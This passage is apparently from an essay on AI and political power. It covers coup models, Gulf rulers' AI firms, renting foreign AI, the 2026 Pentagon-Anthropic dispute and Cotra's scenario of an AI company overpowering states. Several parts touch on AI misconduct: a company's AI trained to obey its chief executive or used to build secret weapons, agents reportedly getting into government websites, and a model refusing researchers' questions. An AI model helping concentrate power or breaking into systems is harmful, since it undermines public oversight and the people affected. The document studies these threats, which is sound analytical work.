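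In the coup model, a ruler of strength 5 can't remove old-elite partners of strength 3 and 4 together. If the AI sector adds 3 to his strength, he reaches 8, which exceeds their combined 7, and he can remove both. But the sector adds to his strength only if its founders can't withhold their support. Founders who could withhold it should hesitate to help him, because he would need them less once the old elite had gone. The AI elite is therefore most useful to Xi if it stays dependent on him, so he has a reason to keep disciplining its members even when they are loyal.

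### AI inside the Gulf's ruling families

In the Gulf, the people who control AI companies often already belong to the old elite. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs both G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, and MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, the AI company that the Public Investment Fund launched in 2025.

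This leaves no separate class of owners for the ruler to bargain with. But relatives can overthrow a ruler, as in Equatorial Guinea, and a relative who controls money, intelligence work and AI is a more dangerous rival if the family falls out. The president's father, Sheikh Zayed, became ruler of Abu Dhabi in 1966 by replacing his brother, with British support.

Families can own AI companies without controlling the technology. American companies design the chips, and the US government decides whether they may export them. OpenAI and Oracle will run the giant data centre that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and took a seat on its board. By then, G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The supplier and its government therefore influenced whom else an Emirati company could work with, without cutting off any supplies.

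### Renting AI from abroad

Gunitsky compares rented AI to an old protection against coups, the foreign guard. Byzantine emperors employed the Varangians, mostly Scandinavians at first, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid Erik Prince's company half a billion dollars to form a foreign battalion. Such guards have no relatives in rival factions, and slave soldiers appealed to rulers for the same reason. A foreign software company also has no candidate of its own to replace the ruler, and its engineers may never visit the country.

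The Varangians, however, had no powerful state behind them, whereas a company such as OpenAI has to obey American law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A foreign government that had built its services on those models would have lost access to them because of a decision it had no part in.

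Renting AI from a foreign supplier can make a ruler safer than relying on his own engineers if he keeps enough officials to run the state without it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that his own engineers have a 4 per cent chance each year of siding with a rival, and that half of such betrayals bring him down, so his risk is 2 per cent a year. A foreign supplier never helps his rivals, but its government cuts him off in 6 per cent of years. If he has kept enough officials, perhaps one cut-off in ten brings him down, and his risk falls to 0.6 per cent. If he has replaced them with AI and half the cut-offs bring him down, his risk rises to 3 per cent.

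The Emirates' plan to run most of its AI agents on secure government infrastructure would reduce this exposure by making the agents harder to switch off remotely. The government would still need foreign chips and perhaps foreign models. It would also need more engineers at home, which would again raise the risk of digital praetorians.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

A 2026 dispute in the United States left an unusually full public record of what a government and an AI company can do to each other. It's an imperfect guide to dictatorships, because the United States is a democracy whose courts can overrule its leaders.

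Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military used Anthropic's Claude models in classified systems, reportedly including in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), in Romanian, citing Al Jazeera). The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

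After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation barred Anthropic from Defense Department contracts and let the department forbid its contractors to use Claude in department work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a judge in California found that he had violated the constitution by punishing the company for speaking publicly about AI. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

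The appeals court's reasoning resembles Gunitsky and Schneier's worry about engineers. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the government's argument that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during fighting. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. But the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The firm also notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals.

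This reasoning could apply to almost any supplier of AI, since every developer trains its models and can update them. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. Hegseth announced the decision four days before he made the formal finding. The officials also warned that companies would stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to such a penalty. But a commander has good reason to avoid software that might refuse an order in battle, whatever its maker's motives.

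The Pentagon could replace Anthropic, but not immediately. Although it had signed similar contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI in June and July 2025, it still used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in the Freedom Bunker blog post *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities", so the change took at most nine months. Anthropic had more bargaining power where it had fewer rivals. The department remained interested in its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

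Anthropic could also survive the loss of its military customer. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but on 19 November it listed on Nasdaq at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. A company with only one government to sell to and no independent court to appeal to could not have held out.

### The White House accord

Anthropic kept its access to the White House despite its dispute with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dined alone with President Trump two days after the company lost in the appeals court, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). On 29 September he joined about 20 executives and investors at a White House lunch where the largest companies signed an accord with Trump.

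The accord recommends that companies set up internal controls and a team to prevent their systems from breaking into other systems. It also recommends an external auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that this committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. Görgen concludes that Trump turned the companies' self-regulation into state policy, shortly after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had gotten into government websites in the middle of the year.

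This looks partly like an elite bargain, in which the government lets the companies police themselves and they support its policy. But the accord gives them no exclusive right to build AI, so they still have to compete. It also leaves the commitment problem unsolved, because it is only "morally binding" and Trump can abandon it as easily as the companies can.

The government also favours some owners over others. The day after the lunch, Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, which will advise the Pentagon on future military technology. Its co-leaders include Elon Musk, whose businesses make the Grok AI models, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. They work under Michael, who still calls Anthropic a supply chain risk. Three watchdog groups have sued over the project's secrecy, and a judge called its work "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes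 UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). MITRE, the non-profit running the project for the Pentagon, says taking part brings no advantage in winning contracts.

A government can punish one AI company because others will take its place, so the companies would be stronger if they acted together. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they plan to launch by early 2027. Its planned tasks include deciding how companies should report incidents, which is far from a joint refusal to sell. But regular meetings could make joint action easier, as daily sessions helped the Paris judges resist the crown in 1648.

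### Could a company overpower a state?

So far, governments have had more power than AI companies because they command the police and can switch suppliers. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that both advantages could disappear if one company's AI became far better than everyone else's. Countries already need AI to defend their software against AI, and she expects armies and police forces to depend on it too. The leading companies are now only a few months apart, but if AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a huge advantage.

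Suppose the leading AI company is four months ahead of its rival. If AI doubles in capability every four months, the company's systems are twice as capable as the rival's. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same lead makes them 16 times as capable, and at half a month they are 256 times as capable. The army might then have no useful substitute for the company's AI, which the company could have trained to obey its chief executive. Or the company could keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons.

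Cotra proposes that companies should have to sell any model they use internally, and train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An independent body would check that they comply. She doesn't want to rely on keeping several companies evenly matched, because a closer race leaves less time to make the systems safe. One reader replied that governments would more likely nationalise AI companies or take control of their models, which would concentrate power in a different way.

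Her scenario depends on very fast progress and on a government that doesn't act in time. AI companies have their offices, staff and data centres in places where some government commands the police. The June export order led Anthropic to shut off its best models, strong evidence that the American government still had the power to act in 2026. A similar order might fail if a company already had secret weapons.

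The East India Company, given a royal charter in 1600, shows that a trading company can become a military power. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after secretly arranging for his commander, Mir Jafar, to hold back his troops. It then made Mir Jafar ruler. By the early nineteenth century the company had about 200,000 soldiers and governed much of India.

Parliament still brought the East India Company under control. When the company ran short of money, the government lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate it in 1773. An act of 1784 put its political decisions under a board of ministers, later acts ended its trade monopolies, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858, after a great rebellion. Britain could do this because the company's directors and shareholders lived there and Parliament had to renew its charter periodically. The process took 85 years, whereas Cotra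 worries about a lead in AI that could become decisive in months.

Indian rulers had no such hold over the company, and some of them rented its army. In 1798 the ruler of Hyderabad dismissed his French-trained troops and agreed to pay for a force under the company's command. This protected him from his neighbours, but he no longer controlled the best soldiers in his own state. The ruler of Awadh, in northern India, had a similar arrangement. In 1801 the company made him give up about half his territory in place of the payments, and in 1856 it annexed the rest.
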